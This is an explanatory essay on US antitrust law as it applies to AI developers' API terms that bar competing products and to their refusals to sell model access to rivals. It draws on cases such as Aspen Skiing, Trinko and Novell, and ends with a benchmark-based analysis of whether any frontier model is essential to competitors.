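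California law helps customers less than it seems to. A state statute voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business, and California courts apply it strictly to agreements with employees. But the statute does not void every noncompete agreement between companies, so Henderson and Lemley go too far when they count California, in a footnote, among the states that void all noncompetes.

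The California Supreme Court addressed those agreements in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020). Ixchel and another company, Forward, were developing a drug for a rare neurological disease. Biogen, which sold a drug with the same active ingredient, paid Forward $1.25 billion to settle a patent dispute. As part of the settlement, Forward agreed to end its project with Ixchel and stop working on such drugs. Ixchel argued that the statute made this promise automatically void. The court disagreed and held that judges should apply a rule of reason to restraints between businesses, asking whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition. It worried that voiding these restraints automatically would threaten common arrangements such as exclusive supply contracts and franchises.

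A coding start-up in San Francisco therefore can't escape Anthropic's clause just by citing the statute. It would need evidence about the market and the clause's effects, as in an antitrust case. California's Unfair Competition Law may be somewhat easier to use. *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers’ Relationships With ISVs*, a guide by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel to disputes over access to software platforms, notes that conduct can be unfair under that law if it violates the "policy or spirit" of antitrust law. The guide adds that courts have sometimes issued temporary orders to keep access open, but that few of these disputes become public.

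### When a condition becomes an antitrust problem

The standard American example of unlawful conditional dealing is *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951). The Journal was the only daily newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, and reached almost every household in the city. In 1948 a radio station opened nearby, and the Journal responded by refusing to print advertisements from local merchants who also advertised on the station. Most of these merchants needed the newspaper, so many didn't advertise on the station.

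The Journal argued that a private business may choose its customers. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper could not use that freedom to destroy a competitor, and upheld an injunction against it for attempted monopolization. The newspaper had used its power over merchants to take away the radio station's income, but had not refused to supply the station with anything.

A condition of this kind can do more damage than a refusal to supply a rival. A refusal withholds only the seller's own product, which the rival may find elsewhere or make itself, while a condition on customers can also cut the rival off from other people's business. The condition is also simpler to remedy, because a court can order the seller to drop it without deciding what the seller must supply to the rival or at what price. The Supreme Court's reluctance to make those decisions is a large part of why American law rarely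 forces companies to deal with rivals.

But a seller can describe almost any refusal as a condition. "We don't sell to competitors" means nearly the same as "we will sell to you if you don't compete". If every such statement counted as conditional dealing, a company could hardly ever refuse to supply a rival, but if none did, a monopolist could offer possible challengers access to its product in return for not competing. This was a central issue in the litigation over Facebook's platform.

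### Facebook's platform rules

Facebook let outside developers connect their apps to its network through APIs. One API, Find Friends, showed an app's users which of their Facebook friends were already on the app. This was valuable to new social apps, which are of little use to people whose friends aren't on them. Facebook gained too, because the apps sent people back to its site. According to the complaint that 46 states, the District of Columbia and Guam later filed, Facebook at first welcomed developers even if their apps competed with its own. This account comes from *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), in which the D.C. Circuit assumed that the allegations were true, as a court must when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

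In 2011 Facebook barred apps that linked to or integrated with competing social platforms. The States said this discouraged developers from making apps that worked across several networks, and that such apps would have made it easier for people to leave Facebook. In 2013 Facebook added a rule against apps that replicated its "core functionality". Apps that lost access could no longer import friend lists, and features that depended on Facebook stopped working properly. The best-known example is Vine, Twitter's short-video app. When it launched in January 2013, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off its access to friends' data that day, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."

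Facebook dropped the 2013 rule in December 2018 and had also dropped the 2011 rule by then. Two years later, the States and the FTC sued, arguing that Facebook had illegally maintained a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by denying API access to other potential rivals.

Judge James Boasberg dismissed the States' case in 2021. He held that a monopolist has no general duty to deal with its competitors and may adopt a policy of not doing so. According to Midpage, a legal research site, he also held that cutting off a particular app could be illegal only under a narrow exception, and that the alleged examples were too old to support an injunction. He rejected the States' argument that the policy was a form of conditional dealing, because Facebook had declined to help its competitors, whereas the Journal had interfered with a competitor's relationships with other people.

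He also dismissed the FTC's first complaint but allowed it to file a new one. In January 2022 he let the revised claims about Instagram and WhatsApp proceed. He rejected the claims about API access because Facebook had abandoned the policies in 2018, and an injunction is supposed to stop conduct that is happening or about to happen.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the States' case in 2023, calling the suit "not only odd, but old". It also looked at the full text of the 2013 rule, which the States had left out of their complaint. Under the rule, developers needed Facebook's permission to use its platform to promote, or export user data to, a product that replicated one of Facebook's core products. They could still build a competing social network without using the platform.

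The 2011 rule looks more like *Lorain Journal*, because it penalized app makers for their links with other networks. It would have been a better test of the line between refusing to deal and dealing only on conditions, but it was no longer in effect by the time anyone sued.

The FTC's case over the acquisitions went to trial in 2025. On 18 November, Boasberg ruled for Meta (formerly Facebook) because the FTC had not proved that the company currently held a monopoly. He found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Meta. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The trial decision didn't address whether the API rules were lawful, but it shows that a similar claim against an AI developer could fail because competition changes the market before the court rules.

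### LinkedIn's API agreements

The US District Court for the Northern District of California was more receptive to a similar theory in *Todd Crowder, et al. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2024). Paying subscribers claimed that LinkedIn gave selected companies access to private user data through APIs if they promised not to compete with it. The subscribers said this kept potential rivals out of the market and let LinkedIn overcharge them. The court allowed the claim to go forward, citing earlier cases that condemned agreements not to compete. It reasoned that the companies' promise could limit competition even though they were also LinkedIn's customers.

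This is hard to reconcile with Boasberg's approach. He treated a refusal to supply competitors as lawful even when the company announced it as a rule for developers. The California court focused on the exchange, in which a possible competitor gave up its plans to compete in return for something valuable. The difference may partly reflect the facts alleged, since Facebook's rule restricted how developers used its platform, while the subscribers described a promise to stay out of LinkedIn's market altogether.

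The subscribers had relied heavily on a 2019 blog post for the claim that partners had to promise not to compete. LinkedIn then produced some of the agreements, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California observed in a footnote that they did not seem to contain an outright promise of that kind. The court couldn't consider the agreements at that stage, so its ruling establishes only that the theory is legally plausible.

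The two sides later proposed a settlement under which LinkedIn would stop using or enforcing noncompetition terms in its API agreements for three years. The judge refused preliminary approval in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn, Plaintiffs Denied Settlement in Monopolization Lawsuit* (2025) reports that he saw "several obvious deficiencies", including the three-year limit. According to Legal Newsline, he also objected that the subscribers would give up possible claims for damages while their lawyers shared a seven-figure fee.

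### Training clauses and product clauses

A clause that bars customers only from training competing models on the developer's outputs would be fairly easy to defend. OpenAI's clause for business customers is close to this. The customer can still build a competing model with other data and buy from other developers. Such a clause resembles Facebook's 2013 rule, which limited what people did with Facebook's own platform. The developer can also say that it is protecting its investment from distillation, which is at least a plausible business reason.

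Such a clause may still harm competition, especially since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have one, so a customer can't avoid it by switching between them. But a company that wants to train on another model's outputs has some alternatives. Meta, which lets users download the weights of its Llama models, banned using Llama 2's outputs to improve other large language models. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". Good alternatives would weaken a claim that the closed developers' clauses had shut anyone out.

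Anthropic's ban on any competing product is harder to justify. A start-up that sends its users' requests to Claude pays for each one and doesn't necessarily learn how to make a better model. If it attracts customers who would otherwise use Claude Code, Anthropic loses some sales of its coding tool but earns money from the API. Banning the start-up protects Anthropic's products from competition even if no one is copying its model. OpenAI's and Google's clauses, which are limited to models, would be useful evidence for the start-up, because a court in a rule-of-reason case may ask whether the seller could have achieved its legitimate aim with a less restrictive term.

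Even so, Anthropic's clause is narrower than Lasercomb's. It bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product, so a company could in principle use Claude to answer emails while building a competing coding tool with another developer's model. That line would be hard to maintain in practice, because if a company's engineers use Claude for most of their programming, almost anything the company makes is built with Claude. The more widely people use a model for general work, the closer this restriction comes to a promise not to compete at all.

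The start-up would still have to show that the clause harmed competition in a market, not just the start-up itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act usually requires proof of market power, and Section 2 requires a monopoly or a dangerous probability of one. A start-up that can move its coding product to GPT or Gemini without losing many users would struggle to prove either, unless it persuaded a court that Claude was a market of its own.

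The start-up might avoid some of these obstacles by arguing that it and the developer are competitors who agreed not to compete. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a national company that prepared students for the bar exam licensed its materials to a local competitor and agreed to stay out of Georgia. The price of the local course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the agreement unlawful on its face, without a detailed study of the market. But those companies had already competed in Georgia, and their agreement divided territory. A judge would probably look more closely at the effects of a clause in an ordinary API contract, because the clause accompanies a real sale and may help make that sale possible.

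None of the developers' standard no-competition clauses forbids customers to buy from other developers. Windsurf and Cursor both did, and neither lost access for that reason. A developer that threatened to withdraw its model from any coding tool that also offered a competitor's would be doing much what the Lorain Journal did. If the tools couldn't survive without that model, this would be the easiest of these cases for a customer or a competing laboratory to win.

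## When does US law make a firm deal with its rivals?

A developer that turns a rival away without asking its customers to promise anything faces fairly little legal risk in the United States. Courts presume that a company may choose whom it sells to. Over the past century they have recognized a few exceptions, in cases about railways, power lines, telephone networks and ski lifts. Since 2004, the Supreme Court has made those exceptions much harder to use.

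### The right to choose customers

The presumption comes from *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate gave dealers a list of resale prices for its soap and said it would stop supplying any dealer who didn't charge them. The government prosecuted it for combining with its dealers to fix prices. *Unilateral Refusals to Deal* (Collins, 2014), a set of Yale Law School lecture slides, explains that the outcome was quite technical, because the Supreme Court had to accept a lower court's reading that the indictment alleged no agreement between Colgate and the dealers. Without an agreement, Colgate had only announced a policy and refused to sell to people who ignored it, which it had a right to do.

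The Court recognized this freedom for traders only "in the absence of any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly." Nobody had accused Colgate of monopolizing soap, so the Court didn't have to explain what a monopolist could not do.

Even a monopolist may have no duty to deal with a company it doesn't compete with. Official Airline Guides, which published the standard monthly directory of flights, would not list the connecting flights of small commuter airlines. The Federal Trade Commission found that this put the commuter airlines at a disadvantage against larger ones. In 1980 the Second Circuit accepted that finding and agreed that the refusal was arbitrary, but it ruled for Official Airline Guides because the company didn't run an airline. An outside evaluator that sells no models would face the same objection if it sued a developer for access.

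### Bridges, power lines and telephone networks

The first big exception was *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). About two dozen railroads met at St. Louis, on the Mississippi. A group of them jointly owned an association that had bought both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the terminals, so no other railroad could realistically cross the river there without using the association's facilities. The Supreme Court could have broken up the association but instead ordered its owners to admit other railroads on reasonable terms and to let non-members use the facilities on an equal footing.

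Maurer and Scotchmer argue in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* that people have forgotten this rule's original purpose, which was to keep the savings from sharing. One set of bridges was cheaper than several, and the Court preserved it while stopping its owners from using it against everyone else. But the owners were competitors acting together, which courts treat much more harshly than one company acting alone. Collins considers the rule for jointly owned facilities well-accepted law even now.

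*Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) extended the idea to a single company. Otter Tail sold electricity in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Several towns wanted to replace it with their own systems, which would buy power wholesale and sell it to residents. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its transmission lines, and without those lines the towns had little hope of getting any. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had used its control of transmission to protect its retail monopoly, and upheld an order requiring it to deal with the towns.

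Lower courts turned these cases into the essential-facilities doctrine. An essential facility is an input that rivals need in order to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 1983. MCI sold long-distance telephone service, but its customers' calls still had to begin and end on local lines, most of which belonged to AT&T. AT&T refused to connect some of MCI's services. The court upheld the jury's finding that this was unlawful, although it ordered a new trial on the $1.8 billion in damages. It required four things:

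1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI could not have built a second local telephone network, and connecting MCI to the existing one was technically possible. The test doesn't depend on why the monopolist refused, whether the two companies had done business before, or whether the refusal cost the monopolist money, all of which became central two years later.

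### The ski ticket

Aspen, Colorado, has four ski mountains. Three companies ran the first three, and in 1962 they began selling a joint six-day ticket that let visitors pick a different mountain each morning. The companies split the revenue by how many skiers used each mountain. By 1967 one of them, Aspen Skiing Company (Ski Co.), owned every mountain except Highlands. The joint ticket continued in most seasons and outsold Ski Co.'s own three-mountain ticket.

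Ski Co. then insisted on giving Highlands a fixed share of the revenue. Highlands accepted 15% for the 1977–78 season. For the next season Ski Co. offered 12.5%, well below Highlands' historical average. A Ski Co. director later told a Highlands official that he had wanted to make an offer Highlands could not accept. Highlands rejected the offer, and the joint ticket ended.

Highlands tried to put together its own package by buying Ski Co.'s daily lift tickets at the full retail price, but Ski Co. would not sell them. Highlands then gave skiers vouchers backed by money in a local bank, and Ski Co. would not take those either. Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million. The trial court tripled the award and ordered the two companies to bring back a joint ticket for three years.

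The Supreme Court upheld the verdict without dissent in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that a monopolist has no general duty to cooperate with a competitor. But Ski Co. had ended an arrangement that began in a competitive market and that skiers liked, and it had turned away easy sales. It gave weak justifications, complaining that usage could not be measured properly even though it used similar counts to divide revenue among its own mountains and took part in joint tickets at other resorts. The jury could reasonably conclude that Ski Co. had given up short-run profit to weaken its only local competitor.

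Later courts have drawn three factors from the case:

- The monopolist had an earlier arrangement with its rival that was voluntary and presumably profitable.
- The monopolist ended it.
- Ending it meant sacrificing short-run profit for the sake of reducing competition.

The refusal to sell at full retail price was strong evidence of the third factor. Most plaintiffs won't have evidence this strong. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Ski Co. had also stopped disputing that it held a monopoly in a market consisting of one town. The appeals court had also based its ruling on a second ground, that the joint ticket was an essential facility, but the Supreme Court did not need it.

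### Trinko

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. In New York, those competitors needed Verizon's electronic ordering system to sign up customers, and in late 1999 they complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. The day after Verizon settled with the federal regulator, a New York law firm that bought local service from AT&T filed an antitrust suit. It alleged that Verizon had neglected rivals' orders on purpose, to discourage customers from switching.

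The law firm lost. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion gave three reasons for not making monopolists share. First, forced sharing gives both the monopolist and its rivals less incentive to build things themselves. Second, judges would have to act as central planners, setting the price, quantity and other terms, which they do badly. Third, negotiations between competitors may lead to collusion.

Scalia placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished Verizon's case from it. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so there was no earlier choice to compare with its later conduct. Ski Co. had refused to sell even at its own retail price, whereas Verizon's reluctance to supply at a cost-based price set by regulators was little evidence of its motives. Ski Co. had also refused to sell a rival something it already sold to the public, while Verizon leased the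 parts of its network at issue only to competitors, and only because the law required it to.

The Court pointed out that it had never recognized the essential-facilities doctrine. According to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*, the Court saw no need to adopt or reject it. The doctrine applies when a rival can't get access, and the 1996 statute already gave Verizon's rivals access.

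Collins thinks the doctrine is "essentially dead" for single companies, because the facts in *Trinko* met all four parts of the *MCI* test and Verizon still won. That goes a little further than the opinion, which found that the third part, denial of access, was missing. The difference could matter for AI because no American statute entitles a rival to use a frontier model, and no agency fines developers for serving rivals badly. A plaintiff could therefore argue that *Trinko* leaves its essential-facilities claim open. But a developer would rely on Scalia's three general reasons, which have nothing to do with telephone regulation.

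### Bad terms and withdrawn interfaces

Five years later the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Trinko* to prices in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). Four internet providers in California leased lines from AT&T and competed with it for home customers. They complained of a price squeeze, in which AT&T charged them so much for the lines and the public so little for internet service that they had almost no margin. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals has no duty to give them good terms either. AT&T could have stopped supplying the four providers without breaking antitrust law.

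Suppose a developer charges a coding start-up high API prices and sells its own coding tool at a price the start-up can't match. Under *linkLine*, the start-up can challenge the API price only if the developer had a duty to supply the start-up, and the tool's price only if it is below cost and the developer is likely to recover its losses later. The same reasoning applies to slow service or late access to new versions, because the Court saw no reason to treat price differently from other terms.

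The closest precedent for a withdrawn API is *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013), a Tenth Circuit opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. In June 1994 Microsoft gave other software companies a test version of Windows 95 along with details of its APIs. Novell, whose WordPerfect was the main competitor to Microsoft Word, planned to use some of the APIs to let people find and open files anywhere on the computer from within WordPerfect. In October Microsoft told developers not to rely on those APIs. Bill Gates wrote in an email that withholding them would give Microsoft Office a real advantage. Novell had to write its own code and released its programs nine months after Windows 95 went on sale.

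Microsoft did not dispute that it had market power in operating systems. It also did not dispute that it had shared the APIs voluntarily and profitably, so Novell met the first requirement. Novell lost because it did not show that Microsoft had sacrificed profit. Gorsuch required proof that Microsoft's conduct was "irrational but for its anticompetitive effect", and found that Microsoft had expected to make more money by withdrawing the APIs. It might have lost some Windows sales, but it would immediately sell more copies of Office, and the court counted profits across the whole company. The Gates email showed that he wanted to beat WordPerfect, which Gorsuch considered normal in business. Gorsuch thought that imposing liability for such emails would mainly punish executives who hadn't learned to avoid writing them.

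Judge Boasberg used a similar test in the FTC's case against Facebook. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* sets out its three parts. The monopolist must have dealt voluntarily, and presumably profitably, in the past. It must still sell the product to similar customers, and its ending of the arrangement must suggest that it sacrificed short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose. Boasberg read the last part strictly, requiring that a predatory motive be the only conceivable explanation. *Trinko* suggests the second part, but Gorsuch had left open whether it is a requirement or just useful evidence.

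### Apple and Google

Some recent plaintiffs have avoided these tests by persuading courts that the case isn't about a refusal to deal. The Justice Department and a group of states accuse Apple of monopolizing smartphones, and in June 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss their suit (Neals, 2025, *United States of America v. Apple, Inc*). He had to assume their allegations were true. The plaintiffs allege that Apple has 65% of the American smartphone market, or 70% of a narrower market for high-performance phones. They also allege that it restricts apps and accessories that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as "super apps" that run many small programs and work the same way on any phone, and that it keeps banks from using the iPhone's tap-to-pay hardware in their own digital wallets.

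Apple replied that it was only declining to open its technology to others on their preferred terms. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple was restricting developers and users, and that the complaint would survive even if the judge treated the conduct as a refusal to deal with rivals. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces trial as federal court denies motion to dismiss antitrust lawsuit*, Judge Neals accepted the first argument and decided that the refusal-to-deal doctrine didn't apply because nobody accused Apple of refusing to deal with other smartphone makers. Mintz's *Judge Allows Justice Department's iPhone Monopolization Suit* (2025) reports that he cited an April 2025 ruling against Google's advertising technology business.

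A coding tool that offers several companies' models is a bit like a super app. It lets users switch models without changing how they work, which makes them less dependent on any one developer. If a dominant developer used its API rules to make such tools worse, their makers could cite the Apple ruling and argue that *Trinko* didn't apply. The argument would be weaker if the developer cut off one company completely because a competing laboratory had bought it, since that looks like a refusal to deal with a rival. The Apple decision is also an early-stage ruling from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges.

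Courts are more willing to order sharing when a company has already broken antitrust law in some other way. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly through deals that made it the default search engine. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search data. An AI developer that used exclusive contracts to build a monopoly might likewise have to supply its rivals as part of the remedy, even though it previously had no duty to do so.

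### A coding company that a rival has bought

Suppose a developer has sold a coding company access to its model for three years. A competing laboratory buys the coding company, and the developer ends the coding company's access. This scenario resembles the cases of Windsurf and Cursor.

The coding company must first prove monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of it, and could lose the case at this step. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel reads an old case against the aluminum company Alcoa as setting a minimum market share of about 65%. Anthropic's estimated 40% of the enterprise market is well below that.

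The company could try to define the market as the developer's own model. It would cite *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), in which the Supreme Court accepted that one brand's parts and repairs could be a market because owners of expensive copiers couldn't easily switch. Farella Braun + Martel notes that courts usually ask whether something kept buyers from knowing, when they first chose a product, that their choice would limit them later. That would be hard to show here, since developers publish the terms that let them cut customers off.

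If the coding company could prove market power, which would be hard, it would do well on the next two points. First, the developer ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with it. The developer might reply that it had dealt with an independent start-up and never with the new owner, and a contract that allowed cancellation after a change of control would support that. Second, the developer still sells the same API to the public. This makes the case look more like *Aspen* than *Trinko*, especially if the coding company offers to pay the full listed price.

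The coding company would probably lose on the sacrifice of profit. Suppose it pays $200 million a year and costs $120 million to serve, so cutting it off loses the developer $80 million in profit. If enough of its users move to the developer's own coding tool to bring in $90 million in profit immediately, the developer has sacrificed nothing under *Novell*. The same is true if the developer's servers are full and other customers will pay as much for the capacity. If the users who move bring in only $30 million, the developer has lost $50 million. But it can still say it feared that the new owner would use the coding company to distill its model, and a court that follows Gorsuch or Boasberg would probably accept that as a legitimate reason.

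A refusal-to-deal claim against an AI developer could survive if the developer had spare capacity, rejected strict safeguards against distillation, turned down an offer above its listed price, and had no product of its own that would gain from the refusal in the short run. Ski Co. told Highlands that "we will not support our competition", which hurt Ski Co. because it had no better explanation for refusing. Anthropic made a similar comment when it said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

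### A laboratory that never had access

Suppose a competing laboratory asks to buy API access and the developer has always said no. The laboratory's claim has the same problem with monopoly power. It also fails the first part of the refusal-to-deal test because the two companies have never done business. Boasberg considered Facebook's policy "plainly lawful" as applied to companies in that position.

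Some laboratories have had indirect access to rivals' models. According to Brookings, Anthropic blocked xAI in January 2026, after xAI had used Claude through Cursor to help train and test its own model. xAI could argue that Anthropic had profited from this use. But a court is unlikely to find that Anthropic voluntarily dealt with xAI, because Anthropic's customer was Cursor and Anthropic's terms were meant to exclude competitors such as xAI.

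*Otter Tail* is the rival laboratory's best precedent. The new municipal systems had never been Otter Tail's customers, but the company already carried power for others, and Collins lists a discriminatory refusal as "perhaps" a separate exception. A developer that sells to almost everyone except its competitors is discriminating in much the same way. Still, Otter Tail controlled the lines its rivals needed, and the developer has an obvious business reason not to help a competitor build a better model.

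Either company could add an essential-facilities claim, but the court would have to accept that the doctrine survived *Trinko*. The *MCI* test would apply to the two companies as follows.

| Element | Coding company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Doubtful while several developers sell strong models | Equally doubtful |
| The rival cannot reasonably duplicate it | Arguable, since it may not train frontier models, but it can buy another developer's | Weak, since it trains its own |
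| The monopolist denies access | Met | Met |
| The monopolist could feasibly provide access | Met unless capacity is short, since it did so before | Probably met, though the developer would cite distillation |

The second row is the most disputed, and it depends on how good the substitutes are.

### Is the rule too narrow?

Critics say that courts have turned *Trinko*, a single decision about telephone regulation, into a near-immunity for monopolists. Michael Kades, speaking as a Justice Department antitrust official, compared the decision to the Wizard of Oz, who turned out to be a little old man behind a curtain. Gavil argues in *Trinko Creep* that the decision's preference for leaving companies alone has spread to other parts of antitrust law, although he thinks courts could still confine it. In *Refusals to Deal*, Shulman reads *Trinko* together with *linkLine* and asks whether any of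 the older limits on monopolists remain.

*Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) also objects to the Court's treatment of leveraging, which means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Product companies fear this from AI developers, who might use a strong model to win the market for coding or legal tools. The Court also quoted *Colgate* selectively in *Trinko*, repeating the line about a trader's right to choose customers but omitting the words about monopoly at the start of the sentence, even though the case was about a monopolist.

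The requirement of earlier dealing is the hardest part to defend. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) say it has caused "quite a bit of mischief". A developer takes a legal risk if it sells to a competitor and later stops, but almost none if it never sells to competitors. So a cautious lawyer would advise against ever selling to them. Gorsuch conceded that the requirement might discourage useful cooperation. He defended it partly because the terms the two sides once agreed to give a judge a starting point.

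The profit test has a different flaw. A refusal that wins more of a rival's users makes more money, so it is easier to defend. In the example of the $200 million customer, the developer avoids liability because it wins over the users of the company it cut off. Gorsuch admitted that monopolists can harm competition while making a profit. He answered that other antitrust rules cover direct interference with rivals, and that judges trying to separate profits by product line would punish companies for being efficient. Those other rules don't help a coding company whose only complaint is that it lost access.

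Slawson imagines a dominant cloud provider that stops renting computing power to competing AI companies and uses it to train its own model, which barely improves. If any conceivable business reason is enough, the provider wins even with an implausible one. An AI developer that blames a capacity shortage for denying access would benefit from the same standard.

Defenders mostly repeat *Trinko*'s reasons. In *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions*, Ostoyich, Morello and Pankey (2026) say that any other rule would be perverse and would draw courts into central planning of prices and output. They argue that the chance of winning a monopoly drives companies to compete. In *Generative AI*, Keyte, Song and Li (2024) note that American agencies have to prove specific misconduct and harm in a defined market, and can't intervene just to make the AI industry more competitive, as their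 British and European counterparts sometimes can.

The argument about investment is strong for laboratories. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and a laboratory with a guaranteed right to use the best one might spend less on its own, leaving customers with fewer independent models to choose from. The argument is much weaker for a typical coding start-up, which wasn't going to train a frontier model anyway. Forcing a developer to supply such a start-up might still reduce the developer's profits, but the start-up would at least be paying for access.

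The worry about central planning also seems weaker for an API than for a telephone network. In *Trinko*, regulators had to set prices for parts of a network that Verizon had never wanted to sell. AI developers already publish their prices, so a judge could order a developer to serve the plaintiff on the same terms as other customers. That would still leave some questions open, such as who gets scarce capacity or early access to a new model.

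If the law made refusals to deal easier to challenge, a plaintiff would still have to prove monopoly power. A coding company that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT, Gemini or cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights, as Brookings points out. As long as those alternatives exist, most of these claims would fail even if courts adopted the critics' view of *Trinko*.

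## Is any frontier model essential to competitors?

As of autumn 2026, most competitors seem able to do without any particular frontier model, because at least three developers sell models of similar strength and the lead can change within weeks. The case for calling a model essential is stronger for specialised work, such as finding security holes, that needs a model its developer sells only to vetted customers. It is also stronger for starting a new AI laboratory, because the big developers all write terms meant to keep such a company from using their models.

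### Drawing the market

A court would first ask which models customers treat as substitutes, and the five percent test turns that question into arithmetic. Suppose a developer sells 1,000 units of API usage at $100 each and spends $40 serving each one, a margin of 60%. Its profit is $60,000. If it charges $105 instead, it makes $65 a unit and needs only 923 sales to earn the same profit. The price rise therefore pays unless it costs the developer more than 77 sales, or 7.7% of the total. Economists call this the critical loss:

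critical loss = price rise ÷ (price rise + margin) = 5 ÷ (5 + 60) ≈ 7.7%

If the developer would lose more than that, its model is not a market by itself. The court then adds the closest substitute and repeats the test. The 60% margin is only an illustration. With a 30% margin, the critical loss would be about 14%.

The model would fail the test if 10% of customers left, even if the other 90% never would. A start-up that relies on Claude therefore can't prove much by describing its own reliance, because the result depends on the customers most willing to switch.

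The test can also miss a monopolist that has already set its most profitable price, because raising the price further would lose money. At a 60% margin, a 5% increase from that price would drive away about 8% of sales, just over the critical loss. Lawyers call this the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case that du Pont won because buyers could switch to other wrapping materials. The test should start from a competitive price, which is hard to know.

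There are signs that AI prices are fairly competitive. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens for its best public model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month at the same prices, 20% below those of the model it replaced. OpenAI would have had little reason to cut the price of an improved product if its customers had no alternative.

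But some customers don't seem to care much about price. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' (2026) index and cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus. A customer who pays eight times as much for those few points probably won't leave over another 5% price increase. If a developer could identify such customers and charge them more, a court might treat them as a separate market. This is difficult when prices are published, though custom contracts make it easier.

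### How close the substitutes are

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. These scores are from October and November 2026, with each model on its highest setting.

| Model | Developer | Score | Downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | No |
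| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | Yes |

The leader in this table changes often. Opus 5.5 led on 27 October. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon in first place in the first week of November, and by 17 November Fable 5.2 led. A rival that lost access to the best model in October could have bought a better one from another company within two weeks.

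Epoch AI, a research group, combines many more tests into its own index, on which Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or about four months. At that rate, Fable's five-point lead was equal to two or three months. GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index by the time Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so the lead lasted less time than that.

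Ordinary users see even less difference. Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1527 points in mid-November. Meta's best model had 1511, Fable 5.2 had 1503, and the downloadable Kimi K3 had 1488. These figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the 39-point gap between Gemini and Kimi means users would prefer Gemini about 56% of the time. The ratings measure only which answers people prefer, though, and many voters presumably ask questions that any good model can answer.

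The gap is wider on harder tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 grades a model's changes to real software on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. In October, Opus 5.5 passed 46% of the time, two OpenAI models 42%, and the best open-weight model 28%. Coding start-ups therefore have fewer models to choose from than the general scores suggest. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the same pattern in Epoch's data, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

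It is harder to judge how good a substitute the open models are. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one jumped from 3 points to 12. The models were much the same, but most of the index now rests on questions or answers that developers can't see in advance. That fits a warning in a newsletter post, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, saying that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue.

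Both can be right, because a coding tool that uses an open model may handle most requests well enough and still lose the customers who send the hardest ones.

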